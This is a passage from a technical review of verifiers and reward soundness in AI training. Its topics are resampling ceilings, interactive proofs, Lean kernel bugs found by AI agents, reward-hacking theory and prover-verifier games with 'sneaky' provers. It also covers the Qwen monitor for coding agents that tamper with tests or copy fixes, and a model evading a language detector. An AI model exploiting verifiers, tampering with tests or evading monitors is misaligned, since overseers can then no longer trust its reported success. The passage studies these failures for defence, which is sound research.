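Extra samples can reduce the value of the result if wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a generator solves half of a set of problems 50% of the time and never solves the rest, and the verifier has the same error rates as before. An answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 86% of the time. This falls to 56% on the fourth attempt and 41% on the fifth, because most problems that get that far are ones the generator never solves. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, the developer should give up after four attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) estimates that the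 best number of samples for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval is three or fewer, even if samples cost nothing. Giving up also saves more tokens than the number of skipped attempts suggests. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) finds that incorrect answers are longer than correct ones, and that problems with lower success rates produce longer outputs.

### The limit for verifiers that give scores

A verifier that returns a score lets the developer set a stricter threshold, but there is usually still a ceiling. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this ceiling depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted at every threshold. The curve starts at the strictest threshold, where the verifier accepts almost nothing.

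Let π be the generator's accuracy, *T* the share of correct answers accepted and *F* the share of incorrect ones accepted. The precision is

*T*π / (*T*π + *F*(1 − π)).

Dividing the top and bottom by *F* leaves only the ratio *T*/*F*. As the threshold gets stricter, that ratio approaches *m*, the slope of the curve at its start, so

limiting accuracy = *m*π / (*m*π + 1 − π).

The slope measures how much more likely a correct answer is than an incorrect one to get one of the very highest scores. For a generator that is right 2% of the time, a slope of 19 gives the same 28% accuracy as before. A slope of 100 gives 67%, and a slope of 1,000 gives 95%. Accuracy can reach 100% only if some correct answers outscore every incorrect one.

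Best-of-N has the same limit as sampling until an answer passes the threshold. If the ROC curve never bends upwards, the second method is at least as accurate for the same average number of samples, because it can stop as soon as an answer passes. It is less convenient because the number of samples varies and the samples are harder to produce in parallel.

Small experiments can't show the limit because early gains depend on a different part of the curve. With two samples, the gain depends only on how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. For example, two simple verifiers could score answers from a generator that is right half the time. The first gives half of the correct answers a score of 1 and everything else 0. The second gives half of the incorrect answers 0 and everything else 1. With either verifier, a correct answer outscores an incorrect one 75% of the time, counting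 ties as half.

| Verifier | Best-of-2 | Best-of-10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises half of the correct answers | 62.5% | 96% | 100% |
| Recognises half of the incorrect answers | 62.5% | 67% | 67% |

Dorner and colleagues saw the same kind of divergence with real models. On one school mathematics problem, several verifiers gave almost identical results up to best-of-3 and then diverged. Across all the GSM8K test questions, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few samples, but Qwen3-32B was better with more. A developer who chose the smaller model after a trial with few samples would have learned only afterwards that it had a lower limit.

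The result may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal policy trained on accept-or-reject verdicts produces the same answers as sampling until acceptance. This ideal policy treats each problem separately, but in practice training on one problem changes the answers to others, so a trained policy could end up above or below the limit.

### Dividing a budget between generating and checking

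Iyengar used published answers and judgments from real models to compare ways of splitting a fixed budget, and found that the best split varied. Each judgment came from one of eight models, picked at random. On GPQA, with 64 candidate answers, taking the majority of nine judgments instead of using just one raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, eight extra judgments per answer made almost no difference.

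The judges' mistakes overlap more on MATH-500 than on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models used as judges, so a majority vote confirmed these mistakes. Going from one judgment to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.05 and of correct answers by 1.03. On GPQA, the factors were 0.75 and 1.07. More judging raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones.

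Checking can also lower performance when there is no alternative to a rejected answer. With a single attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task, submitting only patches that a model judge scored above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no others to submit. The best approach was to use no judge with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

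Always using the maximum of nine judgments was never the best choice. On average, it fell 1.7 points short of the best split on MATH-500 and 3.8 points short on GPQA, while using only one judgment fell 0.1 and 2.6 points short. Iyengar also adapted a rule from earlier work by Singhi and colleagues, under which a budget ten times as large is spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. This rule almost matched the best split on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA.

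Iyengar's own method estimates the best split from a small labelled trial, usually with 32 samples per task, and came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting. But the trial requires knowing which answers are correct. A benchmark's answer key provides this information, which may be expensive to obtain elsewhere. The method also assumes that running tests takes no time or compute, so its results for code would change if tests were slow.

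Verification is still worthwhile. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that as data and computation increase, a simple method that learns from verdicts has a growing advantage over any method that only imitates expert solutions. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving as it produced more answers and checked them itself. This result is compatible with a ceiling on performance, since the ceiling can be high even with an imperfect verifier.

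### Whether checking is easier than generating

Verification can take much less compute than generation without being reliable. Yao and colleagues' best judge of finished attempts used about 3% as many tokens as the agent did. It raised the share of tasks solved from 58.6% to 63.4%, but a perfect choice would have reached 76.2%, so the judge captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

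The same experiment doesn't clearly support the Qwen Team's claim that, for coding agents, reliable checking is now harder than generating a solution. All eight of Nemotron 3 Ultra's attempts failed on 23.8% of tasks, while the judge's poor choices lost another 12.8%, so failing to generate a solution was still the bigger problem. It is less of a problem when the attempts come from many agents. Iyengar counts only 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of 175 submitted systems solved, so a patch that passes the tests exists for about 95% of them.

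These comparisons assume that the benchmark's tests judge patches correctly, which the Qwen Team's claim puts in doubt. OpenAI's audit implies that the tests reject correct solutions on at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some apparent failures to generate a solution may therefore be correct solutions that the tests rejected, while some of the patches that pass are wrong. The comparisons measure how well a model can predict whether a patch will pass the tests, not how hard it is to find out whether the patch does what its user wanted.

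*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that an earlier study of how much a verifier improves on a generator mainly used the same model as generator and verifier, and included only base models, which had no further training after pretraining. The earlier study's results may not apply to today's coding agents or to models trained specifically as verifiers.

Checking a solution is still easier than producing one when the standard is complete before anyone starts. The rules of sudoku fully define a correct solution, and writing an answer key does most of the checking in advance. For open-ended software, the Qwen Team points out that people often can't say everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. A developer can't build that part of the verifier in advance, however cheap it becomes to run tests or consult a judge.

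## Whether soundness can hold for every policy

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a verifier with little computing power can check claims from a powerful party it has no reason to trust. In an interactive proof, the untrusted party (the prover) exchanges messages with the verifier, which then accepts or rejects the claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two conditions such a system has to meet:

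- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest prover gets it accepted with probability at least 1 − *c*.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − *s*, whatever the prover does.

The errors *c* and *s* must sum to less than 1, so Youden's J is positive even against the most effective dishonest prover.

A guarantee can cover every prover, as a textbook example shows. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the verifier picked, so any prover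 will be right only half the time. If the verifier runs 20 rounds, the probability that a false claim passes all of them is about one in a million. More computing power can't improve the prover's odds, but seeing the verifier's random choices would.

Argument systems have a weaker form of soundness. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, defines it as covering only provers that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. For example, the verifier might ask the prover to commit to a long answer by sending a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. To change the answer later, the prover would need another answer with the same hash. Such answers exist, and a prover with unlimited time could find one by searching, but nobody knows a feasible way to do so.

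Beaver (1990), in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, explains that assuming a weaker adversary makes more things possible, but that most such results depend on unproven assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *A Review of zk-SNARKs* (2022) gives the example of perfect privacy, where the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Interactive proofs can't combine this with perfect soundness, but some argument systems can offer it because they require only computational soundness.

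Relative soundness can therefore be as exact as absolute soundness. Unlike the claim "this verifier works for current models", a statement of relative soundness specifies which provers it covers, how likely an error is and what assumption it depends on.

Both kinds of guarantee can extend to some tasks that depend on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations that consult people many times, such as checking every passage of a long contract. Other researchers had proved that no interactive proof can reduce the verifier's work on all such computations, because the verifier has to check every answer if the result depends on every answer being right. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same if a small share of the answers changes.

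That assumption makes spot checks useful. Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgments and a prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change the result. Checking 300 at random will expose the prover about 95% of the time, and 300 checks would also be enough for ten million judgments. If one false answer were enough to change the result, 300 checks out of 10,000 would miss it 97% of the time. The actual protocols are more complicated because a prover can also lie about which questions the computation asked. When questions depend on earlier answers, the protocol that is sound against every prover needs more human checks, but the one that is sound only against polynomial-time provers does not. Both protocols guarantee only that the prover used the human judgments correctly, so the result can still be wrong if the judgments were.

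### The case for a fixed verifier

Lean's proof kernel is the best example of soundness that holds for every policy. If the kernel is correct and the policy can change neither the kernel nor the statement it has to prove, no output can pass the check for a false statement. The false positive rate is then zero for every policy, because training changes how likely a policy is to produce each output but doesn't change which outputs pass.

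*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that people trust this design because Lean translates each proof into a very simple language, and only the kernel, which checks proofs in that language, has to be correct. A soundness bug in the kernel would let someone produce a certified proof of the statement "False", from which every other statement follows.

Such bugs do occur. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel soundness bug that people had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack Lean. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove "False" in two different ways.

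A defender of fixed soundness can correctly reply that Lean's developers have fixed these bugs, and that a correct kernel accepts no false theorem even if nobody has written one yet. But AI developers have to train against a particular version. Unless someone proves that version correct, the main evidence for its soundness is that nobody has broken it, and the strength of that evidence depends on who has tried. The four recent fixes suggest that AI systems are now good enough at finding such bugs to make older evidence less reassuring.

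The software that a developer has to trust may also be much larger than the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point to a Lean command, native_decide, that relies on the entire compiler, and known compiler bugs have made it possible to prove "False". Some provers exploit faults outside the kernel too. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) audited the axioms behind each accepted proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and rejected any proof that depended on sorryAx, a placeholder for a missing proof. The audit removed 4 solutions at one search budget and 8 at another, but none on two other benchmarks, MiniF2F and LeanPhysBench. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) also checks the structure of the submitted code against the original problem, because a model may write code that compiles but doesn't legitimately prove the problem.

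Even a flawless kernel can't correct a badly translated statement, and a policy that writes its own formal statement could make the problem easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found no systematic cheating of this kind in two models on 303 logic problems when the same model wrote the statement and proof together. Separating the two steps changed where unfaithful translations occurred but did not eliminate them.

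A well-chosen statement may still not cover everything that matters. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* considers proofs that a program never breaks a given rule. Such a proof is reliable as long as the logic is consistent. If the claim were false, some run of the program would break the rule, and the logic could prove this by going through the run step by step, so it would have proved both the claim and its opposite. But the proof is about a mathematical model of how the program runs. The agents that broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on real machines, and a proof would have ruled out the break-in only if those machines could do nothing that the model left out. A proof checker cannot establish that, because it depends on the actual hardware and networks.

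### The case that soundness is relative

*The Verification Horizon* claims that no fixed reward function stays effective. To support this, it describes reward hacking as the inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective, and cites *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). Skalse and colleagues prove a narrower result, though it is still surprising.

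"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. If the set contains no such pair, switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must clean the same rooms every day, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy never ranks any two in the opposite order to the true reward. The example then lets the robot choose rooms at random.

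| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic, every day | 1 | 1 |
| Clean everything on 40% of days and nothing on the rest | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. The same reversal happens with almost any proxy once policies can be random. Cleaning the attic every day is as good as cleaning everything one day in three under the true reward, but one day in two under the proxy. At any frequency between a third and a half, cleaning everything is therefore better than cleaning the attic every day under the true reward and worse under the proxy. To avoid such reversals, the proxy would have to give the same equivalent frequency as the true reward for every policy, and then it would rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

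Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result with a different argument. If a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, every policy within some small distance of a given one), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because these sets also contain open sets. A KL limit doesn't help either if the starting policy gives every output some probability, because all policies close enough to the starting policy are then within the limit.

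They also prove that for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies must not all lie on a single line when each is represented by how often it takes each action in each situation. Two policies always lie on a single line. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses the ranking is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is constant across the two.

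Knowing that an unhackable proxy exists does not help a developer much, because the developer still has to find it. The proof constructs one by starting from the true reward and changing it gradually until two policies tie, so the proxy may be almost as hard to specify as the true reward.

The theorem about open sets doesn't strictly apply to language models. Even billions of parameters can represent only a thin slice of the possible distributions over long texts, and that slice contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies. A developer may also care about far fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the proxy. The proxy is then unhackable if optimising it hasn't made the policy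 worse than the reference, which is much easier to achieve.

The theorem shows that the proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly. It does not show that training will lead from the better policy to the worse one, so it does not establish that reward hacking is inevitable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that many such pairs are harmless. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue that policy.

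The theorem also doesn't rule out sound verifiers, because a perfectly sound verifier can be hackable in this sense. Suppose a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects correct answers in an unusual format. One policy answers 90% of questions correctly and uses that format for half of its correct answers, so its proxy reward is 0.45. Another answers 60% correctly, always in the accepted format, and gets 0.60. Training that moved from the first policy to the second would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. But since every accepted answer is correct, the true reward can't be lower than the proxy for any policy. If the proxy reaches 0.95, at least 95% of answers are correct. The theorem rules out a proxy whose every increase is a real improvement, but it allows one that never overstates quality.

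### Why Rice's theorem leaves room for sound verifiers

A footnote in *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem (1953) as independent support for the paper's claim. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, for example whether it correctly sorts every list it receives.

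A verifier is sound if it accepts no incorrect programs, even if it rejects some correct ones. Rice's theorem implies that every sound verifier that always reaches a verdict must reject some correct programs. For example, a developer could require each sorting program to come with a formal proof that it works, and reject any program whose proof is missing or fails. This check always finishes and no incorrect program passes, but it rejects correct programs submitted without a valid proof.

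How much this matters depends on the task. A policy may learn to write programs the verifier can check, as the policies in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments learned to avoid rejected formats. For large software projects, though, writing the proof could take far more work than writing the program.

Rice's theorem also doesn't support a claim about stronger policies. It applies equally to programs written by a novice and by the most capable model, so it can't explain why a verifier that works today would fail later. It also assumes that someone has defined the property exactly. The Qwen Team has a better argument for its position, unrelated to computability, in its point that users can't fully state what they want.

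### A fixed verifier and a bounded policy

If a developer can't establish that a verifier is sound for every policy, it may be enough to establish how often it fails for one policy and then limit how far training can move from that policy. This gives a guarantee for a stated set of policies, as an argument system does, and the mathematics is fairly simple.

Let *q* be the probability that the reference policy produces an output that the verifier wrongly accepts. Best-of-*N* selects one of *N* samples from the reference policy, so the selected output can be wrongly accepted only if at least one of the samples is, which has probability at most *Nq*. If *q* is 0.01%, the probability under best-of-20 is at most 0.2%.

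For an arbitrary policy within *K* nats of the reference policy, let *p* be the new probability of a wrongly accepted output. KL divergence can't increase when we sort outputs into groups and compare only the group totals. With two groups, the wrongly accepted outputs and everything else, this gives

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≤ *K*.

The left side equals *p* log(1/*q*), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. That entropy is at most log 2. Therefore

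*p* ≤ (*K* + log 2) / log(1/*q*).

When *q* is 0.0001 and *K* is 2, the formula gives 29%. Solving the original inequality exactly gives 28%. A policy can reach this by producing wrongly accepted outputs 28% of the time and otherwise behaving as the reference policy does when its output is not wrongly accepted.

Best-of-20 is about 2 nats from the reference policy, so policies at the same KL divergence can differ by a factor of 140 in how often they exploit the verifier. This is because best-of-20 can't make any output more than 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A limit on KL divergence constrains only an average, so a policy can stay within it even if one rare kind of output becomes thousands of times as likely.

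The developer also has to measure *q*. If an auditor examines *n* outputs and finds none that the verifier wrongly accepted, the 95% upper limit on *q* is about 3/*n*. The table shows what follows from audits of different sizes.

| Outputs audited without finding an error | Upper limit on *q* | Best-of-20 | Any policy within 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 6% | 46% |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 29% |
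| 3 million | 0.000001 | 0.002% | 19% |

For best-of-20, an audit 30 times as large gives a limit 30 times as low. For an arbitrary policy, even three million clean outputs can't rule out a false acceptance in almost one output in five. (The auditor can skip outputs that the verifier rejected, which may save a lot of work.)

Training should usually do much better than this worst case. When the verifier only accepts or rejects, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted output to a prompt by the same factor. This factor is at most 1/*a*, where *a* is the share of the reference policy's outputs that the verifier accepts. If *a* is 20%, a *q* of 0.0001 can rise to at most 0.0005, however weak the penalty. But on a prompt that the reference policy almost never answers correctly, *a* may be barely larger than *q*, and then most of the ideal policy's outputs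 could be wrong. Real training can also depart from the ideal, as it did when errors spread between questions in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments. The KL bound still covers such a policy if it stays within the budget.

A budget of 2 nats is small for reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to make the same progress. With *q* at 0.0001, the bound reaches 100% at about 8.5 nats, so it guarantees nothing for larger budgets. A developer can't simply choose a tiny budget, because the divergence also limits how much the policy can improve, as in Aouad and colleagues' bound.

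These bounds cover only strength gained through optimisation. The developer has to measure *q* again if they replace the reference policy with a more capable model or give the policy more access to its environment. An internet connection, for example, can raise *q* without any change in the policy.

### Training a verifier against dishonest provers

Some researchers have tried to train a verifier to be sound instead of designing it to be. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two neural networks. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover always tries to get the answer "yes". The prover can therefore help when the right answer is "yes", but has to deceive the verifier to succeed when it is "no".

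In a prover-verifier game, the outcome provably depends on who moves first. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, without knowing which question it will get, and a complete and sound verifier is possible, then the two networks are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. In such an equilibrium, the prover responds as well as it can to the verifier's strategy, and that strategy already accounts for the prover's response. The theorem covers every prover in the game, including ones that never appeared in training, but training may not reach an equilibrium.

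To see how close a trained verifier had come, Anil and colleagues froze it and made the prover stronger. In one test they kept training the prover. In the other they replaced the prover with a powerful optimiser that searched directly for messages the verifier would accept. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus sign. When there was none, it sent the location of the most convincing patch, which the verifier looked at and rejected.

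| Verifier trained with | False claims accepted, stronger prover | False claims accepted, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|
| A prover that always argues for "yes" | 0% | 1% |
| A cooperative prover | 100% | 100% |

Both verifiers still accepted every true claim. (The paper labels its measure "precision" in places and "specificity" in others. It must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, because precision can't be zero if the verifier accepts every true claim.)

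A verifier trained only with an honest partner was therefore worthless against a dishonest one, and its accuracy during training would not have revealed this. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the test also goes beyond the prover used in training, but it covers only two ways of searching for a deception. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept false proofs that are hard to find. The prover's messages were vectors of real numbers, so nobody could try them all.

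Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, narrow the goal by requiring the verifier to reject incorrect solutions only from provers in the same model family as the helpful prover. They argue that a developer needs protection only from the kinds of model it asks for answers. Their theorem links equilibrium to soundness, as the 2021 paper does, but it assumes that the family contains every deterministic way of assigning solutions to problems. Language models are random and can represent only some of these assignments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the models they trained.

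Those models were from the GPT-4 family and solved school mathematics problems. In each round, the researchers trained a small verifier on solutions from earlier provers. They then trained a large prover to write convincing correct solutions in a helpful role and convincing incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. They tested the verifiers by training new provers to fool them, using three different rewards.

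When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks still worked until round 4. This result resembles the guarantee of an argument system because it covers attackers with limited optimisation, but it has much weaker support. Cryptographers have studied for decades why certain problems are hard and can estimate how much computation an attack would take. Nobody has a comparable reason to think an attack that failed after 8,000 steps would also fail after 80,000. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family.

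They also found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. They suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

The study also tested whether people could judge the solutions in 45 seconds each. Over successive rounds, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but GPT-4's assessments are consistent with it. GPT-4 rated the parts of sneaky solutions higher on average as the rounds went on, although it could usually still find a flaw in at least one part. The solutions that still fooled the verifier were therefore also harder for people to catch, so a verifier that is hard to fool may leave its human users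 with the errors that are hardest to notice.

Hammond and Adam-Day return to soundness against any prover. They show that the theory behind the 2021 game depends on restrictive assumptions, including that the prover sends a single message and never acts at random. They describe a problem that has a sound protocol, but for which being an equilibrium of the original game is neither necessary nor sufficient for soundness. In their version, the prover and verifier exchange several messages, and training penalises the verifier's worst error instead of its average error. They prove that a protocol is sound and complete, up to small errors, exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game.

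Exchanging several messages helps because the verifier can ask questions that the prover can't predict, as in the example with the shuffled networks. In an experiment on whether two networks match, the verifier could pick a random point in one and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other. This verifier learned to classify matching networks almost perfectly, while a verifier that could only receive a message did not improve.

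The results for software were more modest. GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, decided whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols raised accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. The researchers also approximated the worst case by running each test program ten times and counting the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols also beat the lone verifier on this measure.

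This looks for the hardest programs rather than the most deceptive prover. The experiment used the prover from training, so it provides less evidence about untried provers than the 2021 frozen-verifier test, in which the prover kept improving. The theorem covers every prover, but the software experiment didn't train with the methods the theory recommends for finding an equilibrium, and nobody has shown that it found one. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that their approach, in its current form, doesn't guarantee safety.

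## Updating the verifier as the policy improves

Developers who can't show in advance that a verifier will withstand every policy can repair it during training. They sample outputs from the current policy, look for wrong ones that the verifier accepted, revise the verifier to reject them, and resume training. The revision may be a new test, a new rule, a rewritten prompt or further training for a model judge.

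Sampling the current policy helps because training makes exploited errors more common, and an error too rare for an earlier audit to catch can become easy to find. By then the policy has learned to exploit it, so the developer may also have to go back to an earlier copy.

How often to repeat the loop depends on how quickly policies find flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into the judges of a rubric-based training run. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A first check at step 500 would have come too late for all six. Checks every 50 steps would have caught each exploit soon after it started, if the person or model checking could recognise it.

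### The Qwen behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon* applies this loop to coding agents. The tests in its software tasks check only the final state of the project, so an agent that finds the original fix online and copies it gets full marks. The paper distinguishes shortcuts built into the environment from shortcuts that the policy seeks out. Built-in shortcuts include a project history that still contains the later fix and test files that the agent can edit. Developers can remove many of these before training. The Qwen Team deleted later changes from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. But it is hard to anticipate everything an agent might look for.

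The table shows how common various behaviours were in one model's attempts at the training tasks, after these precautions. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Built in: searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Built in: tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Built in: tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
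| Built in: overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Built in: writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Sought out: retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Sought out: looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |

The team infers that its precautions reduced the advantage of the built-in shortcuts. That may be right, but the figures show only an association. If agents tamper with tests mainly when they are stuck, tampering could improve their chances even if they still do worse than average.

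To deal with the remaining shortcuts, the team added a monitor that examines the whole attempt. It records the agent's commands, network requests, use of the project's history, the files it opened or edited, and the final patch. It then compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix or opening a web page that shows it. Each entry gives the evidence to look for, the leak it suggests, and how to respond. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the training program reduces its reward.

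After each training interval, the team samples attempts from the current policy, giving priority to those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. A reviewing agent checks them for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list for the next round. Because the agent also reads passing attempts that the monitor didn't flag, it may find shortcuts the list misses.

The team compared policies trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. A "clean" pass is one that the monitor didn't flag. The last column counts both clean and flagged passes.

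| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | No | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| Verified | Yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| Multilingual | No | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| Multilingual | Yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| Pro | No | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| Pro | Yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
| Average | No | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
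| Average | Yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, flagged passes almost disappeared on average and clean passes rose by about 20 points. Late in training, clean passes held steady with the monitor but dropped sharply without it, even though the tests' overall pass rate could stay high.

### What the monitor's figures measure

The paper's headline figures leave out the last column, total passes, which fell by 7.7 points on average and by 12.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. We should expect a drop if the monitor stops agents from copying solutions to problems they can't solve, so the drop isn't evidence of harm by itself.

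The rise in clean passes is harder to interpret. An attempt in which the agent looks up the fix doesn't count as a clean pass, even if the agent could have solved the problem alone. The unmonitored agent could therefore honestly solve between about 40% of the tasks, if it could have solved none of the flagged ones alone, and about 69%, if it could have solved all of them. Monitoring produced an agent that passes much more often without doing anything on the list, but the monitored policy's 60.53% falls within that range, so the results don't establish that it is better at programming.

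The success rate of unflagged attempts suggests the same caution. Without the monitor, 62.2% of attempts had no flag, and 64.6% of those passed. With it, 98.7% had no flag and 61.3% of those passed. Clean passes therefore rose because unflagged attempts became more common, and not because they succeeded more often. (The comparison is a bit unfair to the monitored policy. If the other policy looked up fixes mainly on hard tasks, its unflagged attempts were mostly at easier ones.)

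The measurement is also circular, because the monitor that defines "clean" shaped the training. A policy that loses reward for matching a pattern can give up the shortcut or find a version that the pattern misses, and the flag rate falls either way. One model in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments got past a ban on English by confusing the language detector. Undetected shortcuts could explain the whole rise in clean passes only if they made up a third of the monitored policy's clean passes. That share seems high, given that the reviewing agent was reading passing attempts, but a smaller one is quite possible.

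An independent audit of the monitor could settle this, but the paper's main text reports none, so the monitor's rates of missed shortcuts and false alarms are unknown. The team did check its task-quality judge against human labels. A study that Gupta and Joshi cite gives some reason for concern. In it, a language model looked for artificial examples of cheating by coding agents. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 for "semantic" cheating, which presumably shows only in what the code means. Opening a web page should be easier to spot than semantic cheating.

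A more direct test would compare both policies' total passes in an environment where the shortcuts are impossible, with no network and no access to the tests. The score would not depend on the monitor. Such a test looks feasible, since the Qwen Team disabled network access when it evaluated a different model on building whole code repositories.

### A critic trained with the generator

The Qwen monitor changes between intervals of training, whereas *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains part of the verifier continuously, alongside the policy. That part, the critic, is a second language model that reads each output and points to one probable error, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program will fail. An outside validator then checks only that point. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

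One check can be enough because a correct output has to meet every criterion. If *R*(*c*) is 1 when the output meets criterion *c* and 0 when it doesn't, then

correctness of the output = the smallest *R*(*c*) over all criteria *c*.

Checking only the criterion that the critic names would be enough if the critic always found a failed criterion when there was one. In practice, the critic misses some errors, and the generator then gets a reward for a flawed output.

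When training Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, RLAC called the validator 76,800 times, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every fact. The resulting policy's biographies were also slightly more accurate, with 88.9% of facts correct compared with 86.7%. However, a program called FactScore both validated facts during training and produced these percentages, so its mistakes could have inflated them. The programming results don't have this problem because they come from separate benchmarks, where RLAC beat training on a fixed set of tests by an average of 0.9 points with one starting model and 0.7 with another.

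Wu and colleagues also tried a frozen critic to find out whether updating it matters. In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones. Updating the critic helped the generator only slightly, letting it solve two more of HumanEval's 164 problems than it did with the frozen critic. Its score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the updated one.

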